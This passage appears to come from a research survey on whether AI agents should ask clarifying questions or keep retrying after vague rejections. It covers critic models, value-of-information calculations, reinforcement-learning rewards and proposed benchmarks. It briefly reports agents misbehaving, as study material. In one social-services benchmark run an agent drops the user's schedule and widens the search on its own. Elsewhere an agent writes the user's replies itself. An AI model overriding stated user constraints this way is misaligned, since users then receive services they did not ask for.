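| Qwen3-4B | 21.56% | 23.25% | 29.13% | 46.88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44% | 34.75% | 36.00% | 41.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63% | 45.31% | 41.13% | 55.94% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56% | 34.44% | 30.19% | 51.00% |

The trained critic helped all four agents, although it had trained only with the smallest. The untrained critics helped the two weaker agents but seem to have hurt the two stronger ones. Kimi K3 fell from 38.56% to 30.19% with a second copy of itself as the critic. The critic's size evidently matters less than whether its advice suits the agent.

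One case from a simulated shop shows the harm. A customer wanted to return a damaged bicycle and get the refund on the card used for the order, which the agent had correctly identified as a Mastercard. An untrained critic advised refunding a Visa card instead. The agent followed the advice, the system refused the return, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. In another run, which used a trained critic, the agent refunded the right card.

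Advice that helps one agent can also mislead another. On a set of web research questions, the smaller Qwen3-4B tended to stop too early, so it gained most from advice on what to search for next. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching, and advice to answer with the evidence it had therefore helped it most.

An agent that asks another model why its patch failed would get this kind of second opinion. The other model might spot a bug, but it can't tell the agent that the accounting program needs semicolons unless someone has supplied that information.

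### When agents called the critic

In the web research and customer service tasks, Qwen3.8-27B almost never called the trained critic a second time, while Qwen3-4B sometimes did on the research questions. The instructions in the MuSiQue tests strongly encouraged at least one call and suggested asking when agents were missing a link between facts, when repeated searches hadn't helped, or before giving an answer. The call counts therefore don't show how often agents would ask without encouragement.

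Agents did better in runs with advice than in runs of the same tasks without a critic, but they chose when to ask, so the runs with advice may already have been going well. A comparison with calls at a fixed step is better evidence about timing. In a test where the agent searched Wikipedia instead of the supplied passages, with a limit of one call, Qwen3.8-27B answered 25.94% of questions correctly when the harness called the critic at step 4 and 19.06% when the agent decided.

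That comparison was selected for the paper as an example where a fixed step worked better, so it doesn't show that schedules are better in general. A schedule's timing also matters, and the best step differs between agents. When the harness called the critic for Qwen3-4B on the supplied passages, moving the call from step 3 to step 4 raised success from 17.75% to 30.88%. Of the four steps tested, step 4 was best for Qwen3-30B-A3B and step 5 was best for Qwen3-4B. An agent that can choose when to call the critic avoids a badly timed schedule, but it doesn't reliably find the best moment.

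### Choosing between a question and a shot

The Battleship study by Grand and colleagues gives the agent a way to calculate when to ask. In their version of the game, a player looks for ships on an 8-by-8 board with up to 40 shots and 15 yes-or-no questions. For comparison, 42 people played 126 games in pairs.

Pairs of people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, but the models that asked the most scored lowest. On a scale where 1 means finding every ship without a miss, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o scored 0.37 and 0.45, while GPT-5 scored 0.72 with about half as many questions. Llama-4-Scout also asked nearly all its questions at the start of the game, while people and GPT-5 saved some for later, when they could ask about what their shots had revealed.

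To improve the weaker models, Grand and colleagues added a program that keeps a large sample of boards that fit the shots so far. It assumes that one answer in ten is wrong. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every board that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and of every other board by 0.1, then rescales the weights. It chooses the next move in four steps:

1. The language model proposes several questions, and each becomes a short program that can run on any board. The share of the weight on boards where the result is "yes" gives the probability, p, that the true answer is yes.
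2. The program picks the question that should remove the most uncertainty. With H(x) as the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability x, the expected information is H(0.1 + 0.8p) − H(0.1). A question with an even chance of "yes" provides 0.53 bits, and one with a 90% chance provides only 0.21.
3. For each untried square, the program adds up the weight of the boards that have a ship there. The square with the largest total is the best shot.
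4. The program estimates how likely the best shot would be to hit after the answer to the chosen question, and multiplies this by 0.95 because the hit would come a turn later. If the result is higher than the chance of a hit now, the player asks. Otherwise it shoots.

Suppose the best shot has a 50% chance of hitting. The player can ask a question whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The best shot would then have an 80% chance after a yes or a 60% chance after a no. The average is 70%, which becomes 66.5% after the discount, so the player should ask. If the best shot already had a 68% chance, the player should take it.

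With all of these steps, Llama-4-Scout's score rose to 0.76 and GPT-4o's to 0.78. Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people, and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, at about 1% of GPT-5's running cost. Better questions alone raised the two models' scores by less than 0.03. The models also needed help turning answers into good shots.

The same method helped in the game *Guess Who?*, where the player identifies a character by asking about features such as age and clothing. Llama-4-Scout's success rate rose from 30% to 72%, and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%.

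In both games, a program can list the possibilities and check a question against each one, but it can't list everything a reviewer might want. The rule also doesn't account for the partner's time, apart from the limit on questions.

### Estimating the value of a question during a task

Two other methods account for the user's effort and have a language model estimate how much an answer would help. Dong and colleagues use the model's probability estimates to calculate the value of information. Given a list of 15 diseases, for example, the model estimates how likely each one is and predicts how a patient with that disease would answer questions with fixed choices.

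They compared this method with several simpler rules, including asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. It matched or beat the best of these rules in 18 of 20 combinations of model, task and penalty, even though they had tuned the rules for each combination. The next table gives the rewards for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of guessing animals and diagnosing diseases.

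| Penalty per question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0, by never asking |

With the highest penalty, the agent would have done better by never asking. A method that asks only when the benefit exceeds the penalty shouldn't do worse on average than never asking if its estimates are right, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Its estimates were also less reliable for diseases than for animals. An agent that can't estimate its chances well may therefore ask too much when the penalty is high, even if its rule for deciding when to ask is sound.

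REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, works without a ready-made list. The language model proposes what the user might want and scores how well each proposal fits the conversation. It then predicts how the user would respond to a question and estimates how well it could act on that response.

REVOIR was tested on household cooking tasks in which a simulated user has unstated preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk". It satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences when its prompt included other users' preferences as examples. That was 13 to 15 percentage points more than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that asked at every opportunity, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

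For the export button, REVOIR could propose several formats the reviewer might want and lower the score of those the rejected patch already satisfied. If semicolons weren't among its proposals, it would underestimate the value of asking about the separator, because it can't predict an answer the model didn't generate.

More reasoning does not replace this calculation. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini ambiguous questions without REVOIR, it rarely asked for clarification at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers improved little and inconsistently. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to work out an answer rather than to decide whether to ask.

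## Training agents to seek information

Reinforcement learning can change the model itself by rewarding good questions, whereas tools, reminders and calculations leave it unchanged. The main difficulty is automatically telling good questions from bad ones thousands of times.

### A reward for each useful question

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on HiL-Bench, the benchmark of tasks with missing information. They trained one copy on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and kept 30 tasks of each kind for testing. As in the tests of other models, the ask_human tool answered the model's questions.

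Each question that targets a gap earns 0.3. A question that is irrelevant, or that repeats one already answered, loses 0.1. At the end, the agent also earns the share of the gaps it found:

reward = 0.3 × useful questions − 0.1 × other questions + gaps found ÷ gaps in the task

Suppose the export task has four gaps: the separator, the date format, the treatment of cancelled orders, and who may use the button. An agent asks about the separator, the dates and the cancelled orders, then repeats the question about dates and asks "Anything else?" It gains 0.9 for the three useful questions, loses 0.2 for the other two, and gains 0.75 for finding three of the four gaps, for a total of 1.45. An agent that asks nothing scores 0.

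The agent receives no reward for passing the task. Rewarding only passes would have taught this model little about coding tasks, because it passed only 1% of them before training. Finding gaps is also a reasonable substitute for passing in HiL-Bench, where an agent can hardly ever pass without finding them all. It would be a worse substitute in a task where the agent could guess the separator.

Because the penalty is small, even questions that will probably fail are worth asking. In the example, a question that found the last gap would add 0.55 to the reward and a miss would subtract 0.1, so the agent gains on average from any question with more than about a 15% chance of success. The reward can therefore rank agents differently from Ask-F1, the benchmark's own measure of asking. An agent that finds all four gaps with 14 questions gets a reward of 1.2 and an Ask-F1 of 0.44, while one that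 finds two gaps with two questions gets a reward of 1.1 and an Ask-F1 of 0.67. Only the first agent can pass the task, but few reviewers would want to answer 14 questions.

### What the training improved

The table gives the results charted in *HiL Bench*, the copy of the paper on the website of Scale AI, the team's employer. Pass rates again allow three attempts per task.

| Test tasks | Measure | Before training | Trained on the other kind of task | Trained on the same kind |
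|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Database | Tasks passed | 11% | not stated | 24% |
| Coding | Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Coding | Tasks passed | 1% | not stated | 7% |

The model found a larger share of the gaps, and a larger share of its questions identified a gap, so it did more than ask more often. It passed about four more database tasks and two more coding tasks out of 30, which is too few to measure the gain precisely.

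Training on one kind of task produced a little under half of the Ask-F1 gain on the other kind. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. But a simple habit of asking several specific questions could also partly transfer, because every HiL-Bench task has several gaps and the same tool for asking. Testing the trained model on tasks with no gaps would help separate the two explanations.

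In *HiL-Bench*, a blog post about the work, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call the reluctance to ask "a training problem, not a capability problem". They also argue that GPT, Claude and Gemini models need different training because they fail in different ways. The experiment covered only one model, so it can't show whether the same reward would work for all three.

Newer commercial models score much higher on Trinh and colleagues' HiL-Bench. In early December 2026, its leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT-5.4. The leaderboard doesn't label its metric, and some older models score higher there than in the paper, so the two sets of scores shouldn't be compared directly. The scores also can't show how much of the progress came from training models to ask.

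### Rewards for what the reply changes

People had to write and check a list of gaps for every HiL-Bench task. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, avoid this by measuring whether the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely. Their method, CIGAsk, calculates what they call counterfactual information gain:

gain = log-probability of the correct answer with the reply − log-probability of the same answer without it

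In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", the user reworded the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. After training, the model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. Suppose the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%. The gain is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, which the method multiplies by 0.3 to give a reward of 0.33. The reward would be zero if the reply left the probability at 20%.

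This reward has no effect if the model never asks, and the model never asked before reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and Meng therefore add a bonus of 0.3 for asking at least once when the request is ambiguous. The model loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask in that case, or if it asks when the request is clear. It also earns a reward for the accuracy of its final answer. GPT-4o played the user and was given the user's intended meaning.

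The next table shows what each part contributed when a seven-billion-parameter model answered questions about financial reports. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

| What training rewarded | Answer score | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
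| Final answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The first row supports the argument that ordinary rewards do little to encourage questions. A model rewarded only for its final answer asked questions about fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests, even though a helpful user was available. The bonus mostly affected how often the model asked, and the information gain made its questions more useful. Without the bonus, about twice as many of its questions failed, often because the model wrote the user's reply itself instead of waiting for one. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

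Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, reward an agent for becoming more confident in the correct answer. They trained two small Qwen3 models on Twenty Questions, where the player has 20 turns to identify a secret word through yes-or-no questions. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, answered. After each reply, the method measures the probability the player assigns to the secret word and gives a reward of 0.1 times any increase in the log-probability. A rise from 1% to 4%, for example, gives a reward of about 0.14. The method does not penalize a fall, because the answer to a good question can temporarily lower the probability. It also rewards winning and penalizes repetition and long games.

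| Model | Games won before reinforcement learning | Rewarded without beliefs | Rewarded with beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

Models trained with the belief reward also stopped repeating questions sooner, even though both kinds of training penalized long games. The improvement carried over to other simulated tasks. In customer service, where the agent has to find out what is broken, the larger model's success rate was 11 points higher with the belief reward than without it.

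The two studies differ in which model measures the gain. CIGAsk uses a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. When Li, Wu and Meng let the model in training score its own questions, its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. Auzina and colleagues had their models score themselves, and the models improved. The tasks, models and reward details all differ, so it isn't clear which choice would suit a coding agent.

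Either reward could work with a reviewer. The training program would need one accepted patch per task, and could then check whether the reviewer's reply made the agent more likely to write that patch. This is harder for patches than for secret words, because many patches may be acceptable. Li, Wu and Meng describe another method, InfoPO, that rewards a reply for changing what the agent does next. It needs no known answer, but a misleading reply could score as well as a helpful one.

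### Questions that the other person can answer

A question about the right fact can still fail if the other person doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) accounted for this in the reward for CLARITI, an eight-billion-parameter model that only asks questions before a separate coding agent starts work. In the tests, GPT-5 simulated the user and answered from the full description of the problem.

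During training, a language model judged each set of questions in four stages:

1. The answers must not already be in the task description.
2. The questions must differ from each other and from those the model asks about other tasks.
3. The full description, which stands in for what the user knows, should contain the answers.
4. The questions should concern the kinds of information that matter most for success.

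Each stage contributes a quarter of the reward. A set that fails a stage gets nothing for that stage and skips the later ones. The order matters because a question about something the user has already said is easy to answer, so it would score well in the third stage if the first stage didn't remove it.

The team set the weights for the fourth stage by removing different kinds of information from real software issues and running the coding agent on 700 of the altered issues. Error messages and similar evidence of a failure seemed to matter most, though the margins of error overlapped. The reward doesn't include whether the agent fixes the issue, because checking that would require a full run of the coding agent for every set of questions.

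The table gives results on 250 issues with missing information.

| Who asked the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI trained without the third stage | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI trained without the fourth stage | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full description | 41.6% | 0 |

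CLARITI solved only three more issues than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it needed 41% fewer questions. It asked about errors in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. On one issue where GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, CLARITI asked none.

Training did not make the typical question easier to answer. By the team's measure, the user could answer about 37% of CLARITI's questions, nearly the same share as for GPT-5 and for CLARITI before reinforcement learning. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the poor result of the version without the third stage to unanswerable questions, which clutter the coding agent's input. That explanation seems incomplete, since that version's share of answerable questions was only three percentage points lower.

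Their analysis of which questions users can answer is still useful for an agent facing a reviewer. Answerable questions tended to involve things a person can see or do, such as sharing an error message or running a command. A reviewer who rejected the export button may not know how the accounting program separates columns, but can say what appeared on the screen when they opened the file. The agent may be able to work out the rest from that.

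### Comparing questions by their consequences

Training can also judge a question solely by what happens after it. In *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025), two seven-billion-parameter student models questioned a larger teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, about mathematics and programming problems that the students usually couldn't solve. The teacher gave guidance without revealing the answer. At each turn, the training program generated several possible questions, sent each to the teacher, and tested whether the student could now solve the problem. It then trained the student to prefer the question that led to the most success.

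A student succeeded if at least one of five answers was right. Averaged over the conversation, training on the student's own questions raised the success rate by 7 or 10 points in mathematics and by 0.6 or 5 points in programming, depending on the student. Training on questions from a stronger model helped slightly more. Being allowed to question the teacher helped far more than either kind of training. One untrained student gained 85 points in mathematics over five turns. That left little room for improvement by the end, and training mainly helped students reach the same level three turns sooner.

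*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to train an agent to look for facts that nobody mentioned. The paper distinguishes horizontal proactivity, in which the agent pursues needs it can already identify, from vertical proactivity, in which it pursues needs that only an earlier answer reveals. An agent working on the export button could ask straight away who will use the file. It would have to hear "the accounts department" before it could ask which separators their program accepts.

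Their agent, based on Qwen3-8B, sends its questions to a search program that returns passages. To create training examples, the team stopped a run partway, tried eight different next questions, and continued the run after each. The preferred question was usually the one that led to all the required evidence soonest. Human judgment would have been a less reliable guide, since two raters agreed on which of two questions was better only 68% of the time, when chance would give about 50%.

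The trained agent also did better than an untrained one in a simulated shop, although it had no training on customer service. In one case, a customer wanted to change the boots in an order but couldn't remember the order number or email address. The untrained agent asked for them 16 times and never changed the boots. The trained agent looked up the account from the customer's name and postcode. A reward for asking therefore needs to discourage repeating questions that the other person can't answer, which is as useless as resubmitting a rejected patch.

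### When to stop asking

Levy and colleagues found that agents learn what to ask more readily than when to stop through training. The table shows their results on three sets of questions, with the untrained agent's figure first in each cell and the trained agent's second.

| Question set | Evidence found with equal numbers of questions | Evidence found when the agent decides when to stop | Questions asked when the agent decides |
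|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 78.3%, 89.5% | 81.6%, 91.2% | 5.9, 4.2 |
| StrategyQA | 78.4%, 85.5% | 87.6%, 86.4% | 6.0, 3.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.2%, 93.1% | 94.6%, 96.1% | 3.0, 2.3 |

When both agents asked the same number of questions, the trained agent always found more evidence. On StrategyQA, however, it found slightly less overall because it stopped after three questions on average, while the untrained agent asked twice as many. The additional evidence had little effect on the final answers, whose scores changed by −0.4 to +3.1 points.

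If an agent with a rejected patch stops asking questions too soon, its next patch will be rejected too if even one requirement is still missing. Asking for too long wastes the reviewer's time, and some of the rewards above encourage it. CIGAsk's model asked a clarifying question on about 26% of clear requests. Only about 16% of the requests in that dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of its questions would go to users who had already been clear. It asked less often on two sets of general knowledge questions, about 6% and 9% of the time.

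The penalties in these rewards are also the same no matter who answers. An agent trained to lose 0.1 for each bad question has no reason to treat a busy engineer differently from a colleague with a free afternoon. Li, Wu and Meng compare their method with one by Berant and colleagues that makes the penalty for a question adjustable. An adjustable penalty seems better suited to real workplaces, but the comparison doesn't show which method is better, because the results reported for Berant and colleagues' method come from a different model and test procedure.

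### Training on "try again"

Training can also prepare a model for vague rejections without letting it ask questions. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model that answers a problem wrongly is told only to try again. Reinforcement learning on these exchanges improved accuracy over several attempts by up to 14% without reducing accuracy on the first.

Of these methods, this one gives the model feedback most like a vague critic's, but the actions it allows are the least like those of an agent that can question its evaluator. The model learns to reconsider its answer instead of repeating it, which suits problems whose statement contains everything needed. But it can't learn from this training that asking a question would have been quicker. In the earlier example with 16 equally likely requirements, an agent that only retries would need at least 8.5 submissions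 on average, however well it was trained. Getting better at retrying could even make an agent ask less, because it would gain less from a question.

### From simulated users to a critic

Software answered the agents' questions in all of these experiments, and most of it was more helpful than the human operators in Ask2Decide, who often rejected a plan without giving the missing fact. An agent trained only with reliable answers may overestimate how useful asking is and keep asking someone who can't help.

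Some of the trained models still performed well with a new partner. Auzina and colleagues' larger model won 31% and 38% of its games when two other language models answered, close to its result with the original one. Li, Wu and Meng report that CIGAsk also works with a smaller open model as the user. These tests show that the agents didn't depend on the quirks of one program, but all the partners tried to answer accurately. Training with some late, partial or unhelpful replies would better prepare agents to work with people.

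No published experiment appears to train an agent to question its evaluator after repeated vague rejections. *Socratic Students* covers part of this situation, since the teacher marks an attempt by the student and then answers questions. But the teacher marks only one attempt and explains the errors, and the student has to ask a question at every turn, so it never learns to choose between asking and trying again.

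In Twenty Questions, a player can ask a question or guess the word, much as a coding agent can ask the evaluator a question or submit a patch. A wrong guess gets only a "no" from the same partner who answers questions. Auzina and colleagues tested their models on a similar game about cities. Models trained without the belief reward named one place after another, while those trained with it first asked about the city's characteristics. This resembles, on a small scale, the change from resubmitting to asking. However, the observation comes from reading transcripts, and a game that consists of questions encourages asking far more than a code review does.

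These results make it likely that such training would work, at least in part. A medium-sized model got better at asking after training on 120 tasks, and some of that skill carried over to another kind of work. But an agent that learns to ask at the start of a task may still not ask after a third rejection, so the training should include rejections.

Training should also subtract reward for each submission, because otherwise an agent with unlimited attempts gains nothing by asking. Suppose an accepted patch adds 1 to the reward, each submission subtracts 0.1 and each question subtracts 0.05. With 16 possible requirements, an agent that only guesses gets an average reward of 0.15. An agent that asks after the first rejection, and learns the requirement, gets 0.75. After that rejection, asking is worthwhile even if the reviewer has only a one in ten chance of naming the requirement. To learn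 when not to ask, the agent would also need to train on patches with ordinary bugs it could find alone, and with reviewers that can't explain their verdicts.

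## How to benchmark questions against wasted retries

Trinh and colleagues point out that a pass rate gives an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement the same score as one that asked about it. A pass rate also leaves out the cost of the attempts. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) calculated this cost for a coding agent that had attempted each of 500 software issues four times. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the share of issues solved from 59.7% to 70.0%, but the average cost per solved issue rose from $0.70 to $1.32. Each extra issue solved cost about $3 on the second attempt, $7 on the third and $10 on the fourth, because the remaining issues were mostly hard ones.

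Ask-F1 scores an agent's questions, so sending the same rejected patch ten times would not change it. A final score after rejections can hide poor asking, as it did for GLM-5.3 Flash in Ask2Decide. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), which gives agents up to two retries with feedback, therefore reports success on the first submission separately from later recovery. A benchmark should also record how each run ended. In EvoLink-Bench, one agent failed all three submissions in fewer than 10% of its runs, but another 25% to 29% of its runs ended without a pass after fewer submissions.

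Dividing success by effort can mislead too. In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) had models play 474 games in which they query a hidden system and then submit one answer. Their efficiency score is the success rate divided by the average number of turns in successful games, so turns spent on lost games don't count. Claude 4.5 solved 73.6% of the games, averaging 12.9 turns per success, and GPT-5.4 solved 49.2%, averaging 7.9. GPT-5.4 therefore has the higher efficiency score, 6.2 against 5.7.

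### Benchmarks with someone to ask

Several newer benchmarks let the agent question someone, but most separate the questions from the verdict. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a simulated customer answers questions about a business request, and a hidden evaluator scores the single submission at the end. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, reports both the share of sessions whose work was accepted and the share of the user's unstated details that the agent drew out. *HoosierHelp* (2026), where agents look for social services, includes searches that find nothing until the user relaxes a condition. In one failed run, the user had a second location in mind, but the agent never asked. It dropped the user's schedule, widened the search area on its own, and recommended the wrong service.

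The closest match besides Ask2Decide is *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), a word game that gives models three items from a hidden category, such as a bat, a seabird and a tarsier. On each of up to 20 turns, the model can guess the category or test three more items, which the evaluator marks as conforming or not. A wrong guess gets only "Incorrect", and the game continues. Across 12 models, success ranged from 12% to 75%.

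This game has a vague rejection and an evaluator that answers questions. However, the player is prompted to gather more evidence after a wrong guess, which influences its choice between asking and guessing again. A test and a guess each use one turn. The game's measures don't include how often players followed one wrong guess with another.

### What Drift-Bench measures

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, tested whether agents do better when they can ask about a faulty request. They started with 350 tasks (200 involving databases or operating systems, 150 involving online services) that at least two of three reference models could solve. They introduced four kinds of fault: an unclear goal, a false assumption, a missing or wrong detail, and ambiguous wording. A simulated user replied to the five kinds of message agents could send, which included a request for a missing detail,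 a choice between options, and a report that they were stuck.

The table gives success rates on the faulty requests, averaged over the four kinds of fault.

| Model | Databases and operating systems, no asking | With asking | Online services, no asking | With asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.8% | 63.4% | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 48.3% | 57.0% | 64.1% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 58.4% |
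| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.0% | 59.1% | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 | 50.4% | 68.3% | 61.5% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.8% | 58.9% | 51.4% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 | 30.4% | 44.1% | 58.9% | 5.1% |

(*DRIFT-BENCH* contains two conflicting sets of results for GPT-5.2 on databases and operating systems. These are the ones that match its detailed results.)

Asking helped every model with databases and operating systems, but it lowered the average by 20 points with online services. Bao and colleagues call this drop universal, but three models account for nearly all of it, and the other four changed by less than 4 points. In the error analysis, some agents stopped following the strict format for tool calls once they could also send messages, and others gave up when a service returned a technical error. This suggests that the questions themselves were not the main problem. A benchmark that adds a tool for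 asking should therefore count badly formed calls separately, or researchers may mistake a formatting problem for a bad decision.

The simulated user had five reply styles. Success averaged 57% with users who avoided giving details and 70% with users who made quick decisions, so an agent's score depends partly on the user's reply style.

*DRIFT-BENCH* can show whether access to a user improves results, but it can't compare questions with wasted retries. It places the faults in the request, doesn't repeatedly reject the agent's work, and sets no penalty for asking questions.

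### A proposed test

Nobody has yet run the design proposed here. It turns the export button into a task with a hidden acceptance rule. The exported file has four settings with two options each: the separator, the date format, the text encoding, and whether to include a header row. That makes 16 possible files, and the critic accepts only one, chosen at random for each run. The agent knows the settings and their options, but its working files contain no clues to the right combination.

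Each run starts just after the critic has rejected an old version of the file. That version isn't one of the 16 possible versions, so the agent knows something is wrong but can't rule out any of the 16. It can submit a file, ask the critic a yes/no question, or stop. Every wrong file gets the same reply, "Does not meet requirements."

Each submission adds 1 penalty point and each question adds 0.75, and the instructions state both values. Stopping without an accepted file adds 16 points, because otherwise an agent could get the lowest penalty by giving up at once. The same 16 points apply if the harness ends the run.

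Parts of this design have precedents. *Schema* (2026) describes a game in which an agent can test strings against a hidden rule, but loses a life for each wrong answer in the quiz that follows. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), looking up a fact reduces the reward for a correct answer by a known factor, so one can calculate when a lookup is worthwhile. The limit to yes/no questions comes from Grand and colleagues' Battleship game, where it was used to stop players from asking for the coordinates of all the ships.

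The test would report five measures:

- **Chance of asking after the nth rejection:** of the runs that reach an nth rejection, the share in which the next move is a question.
- **Exact repeats:** the share of submissions with the same settings as a file the critic has already rejected. The harness compares settings rather than text.
- **Attempts already ruled out:** the share of submissions that earlier rejections or answers exclude. This covers exact repeats and also, for example, a new file with commas after the critic has said that commas are wrong.
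- **Useful questions:** the share of questions that reduce the expected cost of the rest of the run by more than their price.
- **Excess cost:** the total cost of the run minus the expected cost of the best policy.

The third measure adapts an idea from *Knowing When to Stop*, which counts the tool calls an agent makes after it has enough evidence to stop, then divides that count by the number of steps it had left.

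### Scoring three agents

The numbers come from the earlier example with sixteen requirements. With a penalty of 0.75 points per question, the best policy is to ask three questions that each halve the list, then try the two remaining files in turn. The table compares this policy with three simple agents.

| Agent | Questions | Average submissions | Submissions already ruled out | Average cost | Excess cost |
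|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.75 | 0 |
| Asks four questions, then submits | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Guesses without repeating | 0 | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 4.75 |
| Guesses with repeats | 0 | 16 | 7.5 | 16 | 12.25 |

The first agent asks slightly too much, since its fourth question adds 0.75 points and saves only half a submission. Its other three questions are useful. The second agent never repeats a file, so it would get a perfect score on a benchmark that counted only repeats, even though it uses more than twice as many points as it needs to. The third agent's excess is 7.5 points from repeats and 4.75 from not asking.

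A single run is weak evidence because a lucky first guess gives a total of only 1 point, which beats the best policy's average. Even over 100 runs, luck could move the average of the agent that repeats guesses by about 3 points in either direction. The harness can reduce this noise by scoring each decision when the agent makes it. If the agent submits a file while all 16 are still possible and plays perfectly afterwards, its expected total is 4.47 points. The harness would therefore record a loss of 0.72 for that submission, whether or not the guess is right.

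### Varying the conditions

An agent could do well in the basic version through habit, for instance by always asking three questions, so the test should vary which decision is right.

| Condition | Best policy | Its average cost | Four questions, then submit | Guessing without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question costs 0.1 | Ask four questions | 1.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Question costs 0.75 | Ask three, then guess | 3.75 | 4 | 8.5 |
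| Question costs 5 | Guess without repeats | 8.5 | 21 | 8.5 |
| Question costs 0.75, and each rejection marks the wrong settings | Submit, correct and resubmit | 1.94 | 4 | 8.5 |

In the last row, the first submission reveals everything the agent needs, so the agent should submit at once without asking anything. An intermediate version could name just one wrong setting. Some tasks should also contain an ordinary bug that the agent can find with its own tests. ImpasseBench includes both temporary and lasting faults for a similar reason. An agent that asks for help at the first error fails on the temporary faults, while one that never asks fails on the lasting ones.

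Varying the number of rejections takes more care, because the runs that reach a second or third rejection are not a random sample. Suppose a model asks after the first rejection in half of its runs and then succeeds, but never asks in the other half. The chance of asking falls from 50% after the first rejection to zero after the second because the runs in which the model asks have already finished, not because the second rejection discouraged it.

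To avoid this, the harness can start some runs with a prepared history of two, four or eight different rejected files, assigned at random. Asking is still the best move in all of these cases, because with a 0.75-point deduction per question, it stops being worthwhile only when three possibilities are left. But the agent didn't write these files, so it may treat them differently from its own.

The benchmark can use the agent's own work to compare prices, levels of detail and critics. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model solves each problem once and every reviewer receives the same solution, so differences in the first attempt can't affect the comparison. Similarly, the harness could save a run right after a rejection and continue copies of it under different conditions.

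### Controls

To measure how much the record of rejections helps, the benchmark should include some runs in which the agent's transcript is cleared before each submission and the agent cannot ask questions. *Seq@K* makes this comparison with independent attempts. If agents do just as well without the record, then retrying helped them only by giving them more attempts.

Other runs should state the accepted combination at the start. A capable agent then submits once and loses 1 point. If an agent still fails, its problem is producing the file, and asking more questions wouldn't help. The asking gap in Ask2Decide relies on the same comparison.

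Developers should also check the critic. Before any agent takes the test, they should submit all 16 files and confirm that exactly one passes. Necula found that a scoring program that rejects correct answers can reverse a study's conclusion. If a language model interprets the agent's questions, people should check a sample of its answers, as Trinh and colleagues did for the ask_human tool. Bertolazzi and colleagues also checked the evaluator in their game and found that its errors had no clear effect on whether players won.

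A benchmark can test the effect of asking itself by including, as a control, a critic that has no information and answers every question with "I can't say." Each question should carry the usual penalty. If agents still improve, the answers can't be the reason, and writing a question may have made them reconsider their work. If they do worse than agents with no tool for asking, the tool itself is hurting their performance, as it probably did for some models in *DRIFT-BENCH*.

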